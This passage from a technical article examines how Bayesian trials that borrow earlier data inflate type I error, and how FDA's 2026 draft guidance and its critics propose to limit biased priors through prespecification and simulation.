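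FDA gives two reasons not to use the type I error rate to measure how much a trial borrows. The first, which is close to Gelman's objection, is that assuming no effect is inconsistent with a prior that assumes one. The second is that dynamic methods borrow less when results are close to zero, so the error rate doesn't show their full influence.

Calculating the false-approval rate means assuming the drug has no effect, which is inconsistent with a prior that favors the drug. That assumption is also why the rate is useful to a reviewer who doubts the prior. FDA's point about dynamic borrowing methods is weaker than it seems, because these methods still borrow heavily when chance makes an ineffective drug look effective, and those are the results that lead to false approvals.

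FDA's advice also does not reject type I error altogether. When sponsors explore prior-data conflict, FDA wants them to simulate a range of true effects that includes no effect in the target population. The proportion of simulated trials that succeed when there is no effect is the type I error rate, so sponsors will have this number anyway. The dispute is over how much weight to give it.

FDA notes that in a Bayesian analysis, a false positive means a positive trial of a drug that doesn't work. A regulator who thinks this way would ask what share of approvals are false, which depends on how many of the candidate drugs work. The table gives this share for the prior worth 50 patients, assuming that every drug either adds 0.3 or does nothing and that every successful trial leads to approval.

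| Share of candidate drugs that work | False approvals among all approvals, no borrowing | The same with borrowing | Extra good drugs approved per 1,000 candidates | Extra useless drugs approved per 1,000 candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in ten | 21% | 63% | 13 | 143 |
| Half | 2.9% | 16% | 66 | 79 |
| Nine in ten | 0.3% | 2.0% | 118 | 16 |

The last row supports critics of type I error. When nine in ten drugs work, an error rate of 18.4% results in only 2% of approvals being false, a smaller share than the ordinary test allows when half of drugs work. The other rows support its defenders, because borrowing greatly increases false approvals if the sponsor is too optimistic about its drugs. The posterior probability does not reveal this increase because it relies on the same optimism.

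Even a 90% prior probability that the drug works doesn't justify borrowing this much. If the regulator wants to be 97.5% sure, the odds that the drug works must reach 39 to 1. They start at 9 to 1, so the new trial has to multiply them by 4.3. A z-score of z multiplies the odds by exp(3z − 4.5), which reaches 4.3 at z = 1.99, close to the ordinary cutoff of 1.96. To accept the borrowed cutoff of z = 0.90, the regulator would have to start 99.6% sure.

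The table therefore partly supports both sides. The share of approvals that are false is more informative to a regulator than the type I error rate, but calculating it requires a prior probability that the drug works, which the sponsor and the regulator may dispute. The best evidence for that probability would be the record of similar drugs that looked equally promising at the same stage, including those that failed.

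### Averaging the error rate

Several measures fall between strict control and full trust in the prior. Most use a design prior, a distribution of plausible true effects against which statisticians test a design. The design prior can differ from the analysis prior, which the sponsor uses to analyse the real data.

Average error rates work best when a trial borrows only control patients. Best, Ajimi and colleagues give the example of a Crohn's disease trial that has 40 patients on the drug and 20 on placebo, and borrows data from 671 placebo patients in six earlier studies. If placebo patients in the new trial improve more than the earlier ones did, the earlier data make the placebo look worse than it is and the drug look better, which raises the type I error rate. If they improve less, the rate usually falls.

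The maximum type I error rate is 19% over the range of placebo results that Best, Ajimi and colleagues consider plausible, or 11% if the sponsor gives 20% of the prior's weight to a vague component. But the average rate is 2.5% if the true placebo result is drawn from the same prior that the sponsor uses in the analysis, because the high and low rates cancel out. Best, Ajimi and colleagues proved that this holds exactly for normal data with a known standard deviation, and found the same in their example with mixture priors.

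This result is useful because a prior about the placebo group contains no assumption about whether the drug works. But the guarantee depends on the prior being right. When the true placebo result came instead from a distribution based on the most extreme of the six earlier studies, the average rose to 13.4%, or 8.8% with the vague component. With an almost flat distribution, it rose above 45%, because most of the placebo results in that distribution are impossible on the trial's symptom scale.

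A related proposal is to limit the maximum error rate only over a plausible range of control results. *Opportunities and Challenges of using Bayesian Methods to support Regulatory Decision Making* (Best, Bratton and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by allowing the ordinary test the same maximum error rate within that range. The design with borrowing has more power over most of the range. The gain comes from excluding control results that the sponsor considers implausible, so a regulator has to agree on where the range ends.

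When a trial borrows information about the drug's effect, averaging the error rate over the prior no longer restores 2.5%, since nearly all of an optimistic prior lies above zero. Matthew Psioda and Joseph Ibrahim propose averaging over only the part of the prior at or below zero. The result then depends on the shape of that tail, which nobody can estimate well. A very wide prior lowers the average without making the trial safer, because it includes many strongly harmful drugs, which almost never pass.

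Best, Ajimi and colleagues therefore also recommend the pre-posterior probability of a false positive, which is the probability, judged before the trial, that the drug is useless and the trial succeeds anyway. Its upper bound is the probability that the drug is useless multiplied by the type I error rate. To use this bound, the sponsor and regulator have to agree only on the probability that the drug is useless.

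The table applies these measures to the 100-patient example. The prior worth 50 patients is also the design prior in every row except the last.

| Measure | No borrowing | Prior worth 50 patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type I error rate at no effect | 2.5% | 18.4% |
| Average type I error rate over the part of the prior at or below zero | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Probability that the drug is useless and the trial succeeds | 0.02% | 0.17% |
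| Upper bound on that probability | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| False approvals among all approvals if half of such drugs work | 2.9% | 16% |

A sponsor could truthfully report an error rate of either 18.4% or 0.17% for the same trial. The second figure is small mainly because the prior gives the drug only a 1.7% chance of being useless. If the regulator thought that chance was 50%, the second figure could be as high as 9.2%.

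The same problem arises in the belimumab example, which is more realistic. Best, Ajimi and colleagues designed a hypothetical trial with 50 children in each group and gave the adult results 70% of the prior's weight. Borrowing raised the type I error rate from 2.5% to 33%, and raised power from 21% to 77% if the drug worked about as well in children as in adults. Under the prior, the drug had a 15% chance of being useless, so the probability that it was useless and the trial succeeded anyway had an upper bound of just under 5%. They suggest this may be reasonable in a difficult setting such as pediatrics.

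That 15% follows from the prior, which puts the other 30% of its weight on a vague component centred on no effect. Half of that component lies below zero. Someone who gave the adult data less weight would get a higher probability that the drug was useless. The 5% is a share of all such trials, including those that fail. If every effective drug works as well as the power calculation assumes, about 7% of the successful trials would be of useless drugs, compared with 2% without borrowing.

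The paper proposes that regulators agree on a design prior for each product and then hold the chosen measure to the same limit across products. This would allow more borrowing for a drug with stronger evidence, whereas a common limit on type I error allows less. Regulators could also agree on one optimistic and one sceptical design prior, with a stricter limit under the optimistic one. Four of the five authors work for drug companies, which is a reason for regulators to arrive independently at the probability that a drug is useless, though it doesn't make the measures wrong.

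### Setting a limit on the inflation

In *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, Silvia Calderazzo and colleagues let the type I error rate rise above 2.5%, up to an agreed limit, in trials that borrow data on control patients.

Once the new control group's average is known, a Bayesian analysis that borrows earlier controls leads to the same decision as an ordinary test at some other significance level. That level depends on how much the new controls differ from the old ones. Calderazzo and colleagues calculate the level and, if it is above an upper limit or below a lower one, use that limit instead.

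The example trial has 100 patients in each group, a standard deviation of 1, and borrowed information equivalent to 50 control patients. Higher scores are better. The limits are 7.5% and 1%, which Calderazzo and colleagues used in their simulations.

| New controls' average compared with earlier controls | Significance level that borrowing amounts to | Level after applying the limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
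| 0.3 lower | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 lower | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Equal | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 0.1 higher | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.3 higher | 14.0% | 7.5% |

The drug can now pass only if it would also pass an ordinary test at the 7.5% level, so the type I error rate can't exceed 7.5%, whatever the true control result. The lower limit keeps the earlier controls from making the test so strict that a good drug would have almost no chance of passing. In another version, the test gradually returns to the ordinary 2.5% level as the disagreement grows, so the earlier data eventually stop affecting the result.

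Applying the upper limit is equivalent to assigning a greater loss to a false approval when the new controls do much better than the earlier ones. In the Crohn's disease example, Calderazzo and colleagues chose limits of 7% and 0.2%, based on the error rates across roughly the middle 80% of the prior.

In the paper's simulations, several borrowing methods had the same maximum error rate, and the paper's own method lost the least power compared with the most powerful test. The paper presents averages and limits as complementary, because an average is reliable only if its design prior is roughly right, and a limit on the error rate reduces the damage if it isn't.

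Friede and Röver (2026), in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation*", object to how Calderazzo and colleagues calculate error rates. The calculation fixes the true control average and the earlier data, and varies only the new data. But the model assumes that the earlier and new control patients share the same average, so a large gap between the fixed values contradicts it. With the smaller of the two trial sizes that Calderazzo and colleagues simulated, a difference of more than 0.77 between the old and new control averages would be suspicious, and may be close to the size of the treatment effect.

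Some would rather change the model than the threshold. For example, a sponsor could use a hierarchical model, which lets the earlier controls have a different true average from the current controls. If the sponsor considers this model more plausible, it can also analyse the real data with it.

Their objection is a good reason not to treat the error rate under extreme disagreement as a forecast, but regulators worry about the case in which the model is wrong. When a sponsor plans a trial, the earlier results are fixed and the true control average is unknown, so it is reasonable to ask what happens if the two are far apart. A better model also doesn't guarantee a limit on the error rate. Calderazzo and colleagues show that with one common robust mixture prior, the error rate starts rising again under extreme disagreement and eventually reaches 100%. A sponsor could reasonably use a model that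 allows for differences and also set a limit on the error rate in case the model fails.

### What regulators and industry expect

The draft from FDA's drug and biologics centers goes furthest towards dropping calibration. It calls for other measures of performance in most trials with informative priors, though the sponsor and FDA must still agree that a given trial needs no calibration. For a calibrated design, FDA expects the sponsor to report the type I error rate and power over a range of plausible effects. Otherwise, it expects Bayesian power (the chance of success averaged over a prior) and other measures of how accurate the conclusions are, such as the share of positive trials in which the drug works. In both cases, it also expects the sponsor to report how accurate the effect estimates are.

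FDA's device center had relaxed strict control much earlier, in 2010 guidance that allowed a looser limit on type I error for trials using prior information, depending on how much confidence the agency had in that information. The device approach still limits the type I error rate, whereas the drug draft lets a sponsor use other measures instead. A 2007 article by Gene Pennello and Laura Thompson on reviewing Bayesian device trials proposed using the rise in type I error to measure a prior's influence. The 2026 draft cites this proposal and recommends against it.

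European assessors have left the question open. Van de Ven asks how regulators can keep the severity of testing consistent between approaches, and what they should do when they can't control type I error. At the same workshop, an industry speaker described a proposal to borrow control data on overall survival between trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Regulators rejected it as a primary analysis, partly because of the inflated risk of a false positive and uncontrolled differences in the patients and their later treatments.

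Control of type I error is one of the core principles of E20, the ICH's draft guideline on adaptive trials. Frank Pétavy and Armin Koch, who lead the European side of the guideline but were giving personal views, conclude in *ICH E20* (2025) that using Bayesian methods to decide whether a trial succeeded "requires more work".

Pétavy and Koch's example shows why clinical assessors hesitate. In an earlier trial, 20% of control patients responded. In the new trial, 30% of control patients and 40% of patients on the new drug respond, a benefit of 10 percentage points. If the analysis gives the old and new controls equal weight, the control rate falls to 25% and the benefit grows to 15 points. The extra 5 points come entirely from the earlier controls, whose results no longer match those of current controls. Pétavy and Koch ask whether it is clinically acceptable to let an algorithm determine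 how much to discount such data.

Industry statisticians mostly want to know the rules in advance. Best, Bratton and colleagues cite a survey in which the lack of clear regulatory guidance was one of the two main perceived barriers to Bayesian trials. They describe a sponsor that wanted to borrow data from a trial outside the European Union for a rare disease. The sponsor had planned simulations and a study of differences between the populations, but regulators advised that the Bayesian approach might not guarantee that the results would extend to EU patients. Best, Bratton and colleagues ask what information would have let the sponsor and regulators agree beforehand.

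FDA's draft answers part of this by indicating when calibration makes sense. But it gives no default value of c for uncalibrated trials and no acceptable share of false positives, so sponsors still have to negotiate both for each trial. A sponsor that wants approval in both the United States and Europe would be wise to report the type I error rate even if FDA doesn't require calibration. It should also report the share of approvals that would be false, calculated under at least one design prior that a sceptical reviewer would accept.

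## Choosing the earlier evidence and fixing the prior in advance

All the error rates so far are for a given prior. In practice, the sponsor builds the prior, usually by selecting from a larger set of earlier results. If the sponsor keeps only the results that suit it, useless drugs will pass more often than the regulator expects, even under an agreed success criterion.

### How a sponsor can tilt a prior

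The most obvious way to bias a prior is to cite only the studies that went well. FDA's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) warns of this bias and recommends including unfavorable studies too.

A sponsor can also select favorable results from within a study. Suppose an earlier trial of a useless drug enrolled 50 men and 50 women. The sponsor borrows only the results of whichever sex did better, at full weight, for a new trial of 100 patients of that sex. The drug then passes 4.2% of the time instead of 2.5%, averaged over the possible results of both trials.

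Choosing the endpoint, the outcome by which a trial judges the drug, can have the same effect. An ordinary trial can safely use the endpoint that looked most promising earlier, because it tests that endpoint on new patients alone. When the sponsor borrows the earlier data, the lucky result that led it to choose the endpoint also counts towards success.

The weight given to the earlier evidence is harder to regulate because there is seldom a correct value. If an earlier study of 50 patients averaged 0.2, borrowing it in the 100-patient trial gives a type I error rate of 3.4% at quarter weight, 4.5% at half weight and 8.1% at full weight. A sponsor could probably find a clinical argument for any of these weights.

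Reanalysing old data is sometimes appropriate. For example, the old and new trials may differ in how they handle patients who stopped taking the drug. FDA suggests that sponsors consider rerunning the old analysis with the new trial's method so that both estimate the same quantity. But it warns that reanalysis can overfit to "random highs" in the old results. A sponsor with several defensible methods can keep the one that gives the largest effect.

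Finally, a sponsor can try several priors once the new results are in. Suppose it has one earlier 50-patient study, chosen fairly, and decides after the new trial whether to borrow from it. A useless drug then has two chances to pass, each 2.5%. Both analyses use the new data, so their results often agree, and the chance that the drug passes at least one is a little under 4%.

### The best of three studies

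Suppose a useless product has been tested in three earlier studies of 50 patients each. For a new 100-patient trial, the sponsor borrows only the study with the highest average result, at full weight. As before, individual results have a standard deviation of 1, and the trial succeeds if the posterior probability of benefit exceeds 97.5%.

Write b for the average in the best earlier study. The formula for the 100-patient example gives the cutoff on the new trial's z-score:

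z > (1.96 × √150 − 50 × b) / 10 = 2.40 − 5 × b.

If b is 0.2, the cutoff is 1.40 and the product passes 8.1% of the time. The overall rate is an average over the values b could take. The best of three is below some value only if all three are below it, so the probability of that is the cube of the probability for a single study. For example, one study of a useless product has a 76.0% chance of averaging below 0.1, and the chance that all three do is 0.760³, or 43.9%.

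| Average in the best earlier study | How often this happens | How often the product then passes | Contribution to the overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0 | 12.5% | 0.47% | 0.06 points |
| 0 to 0.1 | 31.4% | 1.76% | 0.55 points |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 34.3% | 4.96% | 1.70 points |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 16.8% | 11.8% | 1.98 points |
| Above 0.3 | 5.0% | 26.4% | 1.32 points |
| All cases | 100% | | 5.6% |

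The type I error rates in previous sections were calculated with the earlier data held fixed, but this average has to let the earlier results vary because the sponsor is choosing among them. If the sponsor had named one of the three studies before any of them began, the new and old patients together would be an ordinary sample of 150 and the average would be 2.5%, so the whole increase to 5.6% comes from the selection.

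The false-approval rate rises with the number of earlier studies a sponsor can choose from, to 7.7% for the best of five and 11.3% for the best of ten. If the sponsor picks the best of three and can also drop the borrowing after seeing the new results, the rate is 6.1%.

Suppose the three studies averaged −0.10, 0.02 and 0.20. If the sponsor uses only the best one, the new patients have to average more than 0.14. If it uses all three at one-third weight, the prior is still worth 50 patients, but its mean is 0.04 and the new patients have to average more than 0.22. If it uses all three at full weight, the new patients have to average more than 0.25.

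The selected prior doesn't look suspicious by itself. The 2010 device guidance gives reviewers two numerical checks: the probability of benefit from the prior alone should be below the success threshold, and the prior may be too informative if it borrows more patients than the new trial enrolls. A prior worth 50 patients with a mean of 0.2 puts the probability of benefit at 92%, so it passes both. In the best-of-three example, the selected prior would fail the first check only about 7% of the time. A reviewer has to know about the other two studies to find the problem.

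### Rules for selecting the evidence

In its 2026 draft, FDA asks sponsors to build a prior much as researchers conduct a systematic review, in which they collect all the studies on a question under rules written beforehand. FDA's recommendations can be arranged as a step-by-step procedure.

1. Before searching, the sponsor writes down which kinds of evidence will qualify and what each kind may be used for. A rule might admit every randomised, placebo-controlled trial of the drug in the same disease that measured the same endpoint at 12 weeks. If the three studies in the example had the same design, such a rule would admit all of them or none.
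2. The sponsor searches for everything that might be relevant. FDA's list includes earlier trials of the drug in the same or related conditions, laboratory studies, data from routine care, and expert guidelines. The search has to cover evidence that the effect is small or absent.
3. The sponsor describes each source it used, lists each one it excluded, and gives the reasons. It also explains what it did to avoid selecting favorable results.
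4. The sponsor judges how relevant each source is. FDA's factors are the similarity of the patients, endpoint and treatment conditions, the handling of events such as stopping treatment, differences in measurement, the age of the data, and changes in medical care since then.
5. The sponsor chooses a method for combining the sources and a weight for the result, and justifies the weight by the quality and relevance of the data.

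The list of exclusions is probably the most useful part for a reviewer. If the excluded studies had worse results than the included ones, the reviewer can ask whether the stated reasons would also have ruled out a study the sponsor kept. The list will omit any study the search missed, so the reviewer also needs an independent record of what exists. Companies that need the FDA's permission to test an unapproved device must already submit a complete report of prior investigations, and a reviewer can compare that report with the prior.

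Borrowing a comparison from a randomised trial usually takes fewer assumptions than borrowing a single group of patients, such as an old placebo group. FDA prefers data on individual patients to published averages, because the statistician can then adjust for differences in age or severity. In its comment on the draft, Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, noted that some sponsors can't share complete datasets with FDA because of third parties' legal or proprietary rights. A sponsor that leaves out a source for this reason should still report the source's published results.

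The device guidance adds a test of relevance, which is that clinicians should have no reason to expect the new trial to differ from the earlier ones in a particular direction. A study cherry-picked for its result fails this test. The best of three 50-patient studies of a useless product has an estimated effect of 0.12 on average, so anyone who knows how the sponsor chose it should expect the next study to do worse.

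Sponsors sometimes have no data to inform a judgment, such as how likely it is that children respond to a drug as adults do. FDA allows them to put such questions to specialists in a formal elicitation exercise, in which the specialists state their uncertainty as numbers. In a mixture prior, for instance, FDA interprets the weight on the earlier data as the probability that those data apply. If five specialists gave 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, a sponsor could use the average, 60%, as the weight. The sponsor should first consult FDA on the scope of the exercise and fix the method in advance. It should also have to explain its choice of specialists, which can bias the prior as easily as the choice of studies can.

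FDA is wary of priors that rest mainly on opinion. In 2010 it cautioned that approval of a device could be delayed or jeopardized if members of an advisory panel disagreed with the experts behind the prior. Oke (2026), in *Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them*, goes further and calls for priors to be justified by the empirical research literature rather than by single expert opinions. Oke also suggests translating a prior into data that could be added to the study, and examining the source of those data as critically as the study itself. In the best-of-three example, the sponsor is in effect adding 50 patients who improved by 0.2 on average, which raises the question of what happened to the other 100.

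### Priors that start from doubt

A sceptical prior treats large benefits as unlikely. FDA suggests using one when several closely related drugs have failed, or when a new drug is unlikely to improve much on an existing one. It notes that such priors have not been standard practice in drug development.

Part of the reason is that the sponsor would need a larger trial to keep the same power. In the 100-patient trial, the prior centred on zero and worth 50 patients lowers the false-approval rate to 0.8%, but it also lowers power at a true effect of 0.3 from 85% to 73%. The sponsor would need about 125 patients to get back to 85%. Few companies will volunteer for this, so a sceptical prior is more likely to come from the regulator or be used in a second analysis. If the trial still succeeds under that prior, the reviewer has much less need to trust the sponsor's choice of evidence.

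Sceptical priors are also useful when a trial may stop early. If the sponsor analyses the results after 50 patients and again after 100, with a flat prior and a 97.5% threshold each time, a useless drug passes 4.2% of the time because it has two chances to pass. A prior centred on zero and worth about 16 patients brings the rate back to 2.5%. The z-score then has to exceed 2.25 at the first analysis and 2.11 at the second. The first requirement is stricter because the prior counts for more when there are fewer patients, which is what FDA means when it says that scepticism counterbalances early random highs.

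### Greenland's objection and the replies

Sander Greenland, who once taught a workshop on Bayesian methods at FDA, is the draft's best-known critic on this subject. A slide from one of his talks reads, "Bayesian statistics is wonderful, until other people start doing it." He told Undark he worries that the agency may be giving researchers a chance to massage their data towards a preferred outcome.

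A numerical example supports his complaint about "weakly informative" priors, a label with no standard definition. A prior worth 10 patients may sound weak beside a trial of 100, but it raises the type I error rate from 2.5% to 4.0% if its mean is 0.3, and to 7.3% if its mean is 0.6. The label describes the prior's weight, but the type I error rate also depends on the prior's mean.

The drug industry also wants definitions, for a different reason. According to RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods*, the trade group PhRMA asked FDA to define noninformative, minimally informative and sceptical priors, or to cite literature that does, and to set separate expectations for them. PhRMA was concerned that heavy documentation would discourage sponsors from using noninformative priors, which contain little to justify. A numerical definition, such as a maximum effective sample size together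 with a limit on the prior probability of benefit, would meet both requests.

The statisticians Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek support the draft but share part of Greenland's worry. In their *JAMA* commentary, *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, they acknowledge the concern that sponsors could insert optimistic assumptions by choosing a favorable prior. They propose that the sponsor state the prior clearly and that readers and reviewers be able to assess its influence on the result. They think FDA's draft already does a good job on both. They find its advice on success criteria less concrete, but accept this as long as the parties agree on the criteria in advance.

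These rules are necessary, but they would not have stopped the sponsor in the best-of-three example. That sponsor could state its prior exactly and show how much the result depends on it without mentioning the two weaker studies. FDA's draft addresses this by demanding a predefined search and a list of exclusions, so it is stricter about selecting studies than the commentary is.

Greenland also doubts whether FDA will stick to its own rules. Gelman and colleagues cite a survey of 912 FDA applications, which found that decisions did not consistently cite earlier reasoning and that some approvals after a further review came from new interpretations of existing evidence. They see this as a reason to use Bayesian methods, because a formal prior puts the agency's use of outside evidence on record. The survey can also support Greenland's doubt, since a written prior restrains a sponsor only if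 reviewers apply the same standard to everyone. A commenter on Witold Więcek's blog post about the draft made a similar point, that FDA will have to stay consistent while reviewers change and bring their own priors.

Other defenders are less worried. Frank Harrell, a Vanderbilt biostatistician who advised FDA on the draft, celebrates it in *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026) and argues that it opens the way to more useful measures of evidence. Undark also found people more confident than Greenland that FDA could put effective guardrails in place. The commenter on Więcek's post wrote that FDA has lately worried more about the borrowed data than about the method, so when consultants say that FDA rejected Bayes, they often mean it did not trust the data. If so, FDA is already right to focus on the borrowed data.

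Więcek criticized the draft for leaving too much open. Outside pediatrics and rare diseases, FDA will consider informative priors case by case, which he thought was not very helpful guidance. Duke-Margolis made the same complaint about discounting and asked FDA to put its advice on methods such as down-weighting in the final guidance, rather than settle it during or after each review. Negotiating each prior separately lets FDA fit the prior's weight to the evidence, but it also makes unequal treatment harder to notice.

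### What to fix before the trial starts

In its draft, FDA asks sponsors to specify and justify the full details of the prior in the protocol. Long technical material can go in a simulation report or in the statistical analysis plan, which sets out the calculations. The table lists the choices a sponsor could otherwise adjust after seeing the results.

| Choice | What the sponsor should record | What it could do if the choice stayed open |
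| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources | Rules for inclusion, the studies used, the studies excluded and the reasons | Drop an earlier study that turns out to hurt |
| Model | The data model, how the sources are combined, and the assumed relationship between old and new patients | Switch to a model that finds the old and new results more alike |
| Weight | The discounting method and every setting that affects the amount of borrowing | Raise the weight until the trial succeeds |
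| Threshold | The smallest worthwhile effect and the required probability, for each main endpoint and each interim analysis | Relax the criterion to fit the result |
| Sensitivity analyses | The alternative priors, including some with more and less borrowing | Report only the alternatives that agree |

Dynamic discounting needs particular care because it has more settings to specify in advance. With a fixed-weight prior, the sponsor has to specify only one number, the weight, after choosing the studies. With a dynamic method, the sponsor also has to specify how to measure agreement between the old and new data, and how quickly borrowing falls as they diverge. A protocol that says only "use a robust mixture prior" leaves open the starting weight and the width of the vague component, which both affect the error rate and can change the trial's conclusion.

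The sponsor should send all of this to FDA at the design stage, early enough for the agency to respond before the trial begins. FDA recommends a meeting for complex designs and warns that agreeing on a prior takes time, which the sponsor must plan for. Early submission also gives FDA a dated record of the prior, so a reviewer can see whether the final analysis uses a different one.

The European Medicines Agency also intends to stress early contact, but it has not yet decided how much detail belongs in the protocol or the analysis plan. Until it does, sponsors planning a European application could reasonably use FDA's list. China's drug regulator published its own guidance on Bayesian borrowing shortly after FDA's draft, as Duke-Margolis noted, so a global trial may have to satisfy a third set of requirements.

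### When the sponsor already knows the earlier results

Prespecification works less well for old data than for new, because a sponsor that knows which studies succeeded can write an inclusion rule that sounds neutral but excludes the failures. For example, requiring at least 12 weeks of treatment may be sensible in itself, but a sponsor could choose that minimum to exclude an eight-week study with disappointing results.

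FDA's partial remedy is to settle the details of the borrowing method while the sponsor is still blinded to the results of the trials it will borrow from. For example, a company planning its large final trial while a smaller one is still running could commit to borrowing the smaller trial's data at half weight, whatever the results. It then couldn't choose the study or the weight based on those results. To make this credible, the company would need to document who had access to the results and when.

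Blinding removes the selection, but if the smaller trial happens to do very well by chance, the prior will still be too optimistic and the type I error rate in the final trial will still be high. Blinding is also no longer possible for much of the evidence that sponsors most want to borrow. Adult trials of an approved drug, for example, are usually finished and published before anyone designs the children's trial.

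Even a sponsor that follows every rule introduces some selection when it decides whether to go ahead, because companies rarely pay for a large trial after a discouraging small one. Suppose a sponsor commits in advance to borrowing a single 50-patient study at full weight, but runs the 100-patient trial only if the earlier average is above zero. Among the useless drugs that reach the new trial, 4.7% pass. The rate rises to 8.1% if the sponsor requires an earlier average above 0.1. Without borrowing, it would be 2.5% in both cases, because the result would depend only on the new trial.

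No one in that example acted improperly, and a complete list of studies would not reveal a problem. The best protection is to assume that earlier results are somewhat too good whenever they prompted the new trial. A sponsor can allow for this by giving the earlier study less weight or by moving the prior's mean towards zero. FDA's draft permits the second approach in general terms, through a model with an explicit bias parameter, when there is reliable evidence or suspicion of bias.

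### Changing the plan later

The 2010 device guidance is stricter than the drug draft about agreement. It states that designing a Bayesian trial involves prespecifying the prior information and the model, and agreeing on both with FDA. Reaching agreement often takes several rounds, so FDA recommends early meetings and suggests that a formal agreement meeting may be appropriate for the choice of prior information.

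After that, a change to the prior or the model "may imperil the scientific validity of the trial results". FDA also recommends that sponsors do not switch from a frequentist to a Bayesian analysis, or the reverse, once the trial has started, and calls such after-the-fact analyses scientifically unsound. In the earlier calculation, a useless drug passes nearly 4% of the time if the sponsor can choose between the ordinary test and the analysis with borrowing, even though each analysis alone would average 2.5%.

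An FDA advisory panel may question a prior even after the sponsor and the agency have agreed on it, so the sponsor has to be ready to defend it again on clinical and statistical grounds. Although this further review is inconvenient for companies, it is useful for patients because the panel may be the first group to examine the prior without having helped to negotiate it.

FDA says a sponsor may be able to salvage some information from a trial that departed from its plan by using its data as the prior for a new Bayesian trial, planned in advance. The old data then contribute to the conclusion only in combination with data from new patients.

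Strict rules against changing the prior are a problem when there is a good reason to change it. Medical care might improve halfway through a trial, for example, making old placebo data irrelevant. Gelman and his co-authors would let scientists revise the prior then. A workable compromise is to keep the prespecified analysis as the test of success and report the revised one beside it, with the date of the change and what the sponsor knew at the time. The sponsor can also plan for foreseeable changes, for instance by stating in the protocol that the earlier data will get zero weight if a new standard treatment arrives.

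### Using the same evidence more than once

Bayesian updating is meant to accumulate evidence. The device guidance uses the phrase "Today's posterior is tomorrow's prior" and lets a company use the results of its approval trial as prior information for safety monitoring after the product goes on sale, provided the trial reflects how people then use the device. This is sound as long as each patient's data are counted only once.

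Counting the same patients twice raises the false-positive rate. Suppose a 100-patient trial borrows an earlier 50-patient study at full weight, and a reviewer then combines the published result with that same earlier study, treating the two as independent. For a useless drug, the combined analysis exceeds the usual cutoff 5.5% of the time instead of 2.5%. This increase is about as large as the one from picking the best of three studies, and it can happen unintentionally.

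Two new trials that borrow from the same earlier study also confirm each other less than they seem. Suppose the regulator asks for two positive trials of 100 patients each. Without borrowing, a useless drug passes both about once in 1,600 attempts. If both trials borrow one earlier 50-patient study at full weight, the drug passes both about once in 375 attempts, because a lucky result in the earlier study improves its chances in each trial. If the sponsor picked that study as the best of three, the drug passes both about once in 136 attempts.

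A similar problem arises across companies when several sponsors borrow data from the same placebo patients in old trials. If those patients happened to do badly, every drug compared with them looks better than it is. False approvals then cluster, and a reviewer who looks at one application at a time won't see their shared cause.

FDA's draft sets no rule on any of this, and the European Medicines Agency has so far only listed it as a topic. Until regulators decide, an application could state which earlier patients each prior draws on and also report every trial's result without borrowing. A reviewer could then combine the new results with the old data and count each patient only once. When companies share data, only the regulator sees all the applications, so it would have to keep the record of which priors use which patients.

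## Simulating the design and reading the simulation report

After fixing the prior and the success criterion, the sponsor must show how the trial would perform. A design's operating characteristics are how often it would pass ineffective and effective drugs over many hypothetical repetitions, and how accurate its estimates would be. Simple formulas give most of these for the 100-patient example. Designs with dynamic discounting, interim analyses or several endpoints seldom have such formulas, so the sponsor simulates thousands of trials. Because the sponsor knows the true effect in each simulated trial, it can count how often the analysis reaches the right conclusion.

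### How to run the simulation

*Alternative prior specifications and extension to hybrid-controlled trials in Bayesian designs* (Murasaki, Ohigashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a short version of the procedure that estimates only the chance of success. The full version has six steps.

1. Choose the true effect. It can be a single value, such as zero, or a random draw from a distribution of plausible effects.
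2. Choose the nuisance values. These are quantities that nobody is testing but that affect the result, such as how much patients vary, how well control patients do, and how fast patients enroll. If the true standard deviation in the 100-patient example were 1.2 and the analysis still assumed 1, the ordinary test's type I error rate would double to 5.1%.
3. Generate the results of one trial from those values.
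4. Apply the prespecified analysis exactly as the protocol describes it. Record the verdict, the estimated effect and the 95% credible interval, the range that contains the effect with 95% posterior probability.
5. Repeat many times, for example 10,000.
6. Tabulate the type I error rate or power for each scenario, along with the accuracy of the estimates. Bias is the average estimate minus the true effect. Mean squared error is the average squared gap between the estimate and the true effect, so it reflects both bias and random scatter. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true effect.

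Suppose the 100 patients in one simulated trial of a useless drug average 0.12. The trial fails the ordinary test. With the prior worth 50 patients and centred on 0.3, the estimate is (100 × 0.12 + 50 × 0.3) / 150 = 0.18 and the probability of benefit is 98.6%, so the trial succeeds. The sponsor records a false approval, an error of 0.18, and an interval from 0.02 to 0.34 that misses the true value of zero.

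### How many simulated trials are enough

Simulated results contain random error. With 10,000 trials, an estimated type I error rate of 2.5% has a standard error of √(0.025 × 0.975 / 10,000), or about 0.16 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2.2% to 2.8%. With 1,000 trials the standard error is about 0.5 points, too large to tell 2.5% from 3%. The simulations in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* used 200,000 samples, which reduces the standard error to about 0.03 points.

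This error matters most when the sponsor uses simulation to tune the design. FDA describes an iterative process in which sponsors adjust the sample size, prior and success criterion until the design performs as they want. Suppose a sponsor tries five versions, each with a true type I error rate of 2.6%, and simulates each one 10,000 times. The chance that at least one simulation estimates the rate at 2.5% or less is about 80%. The remedy is to simulate the chosen design again with new random numbers and report the second result.

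### The 100-patient example as a performance table

The table gives the chance of success for the ordinary test, the fixed prior worth 50 patients, and the mixture that weights that prior and a vague one equally.

| True effect | No borrowing | Fixed prior | Half-and-half mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.5% | 18.4% | 8.3% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 54% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 86% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 98% | 95% |

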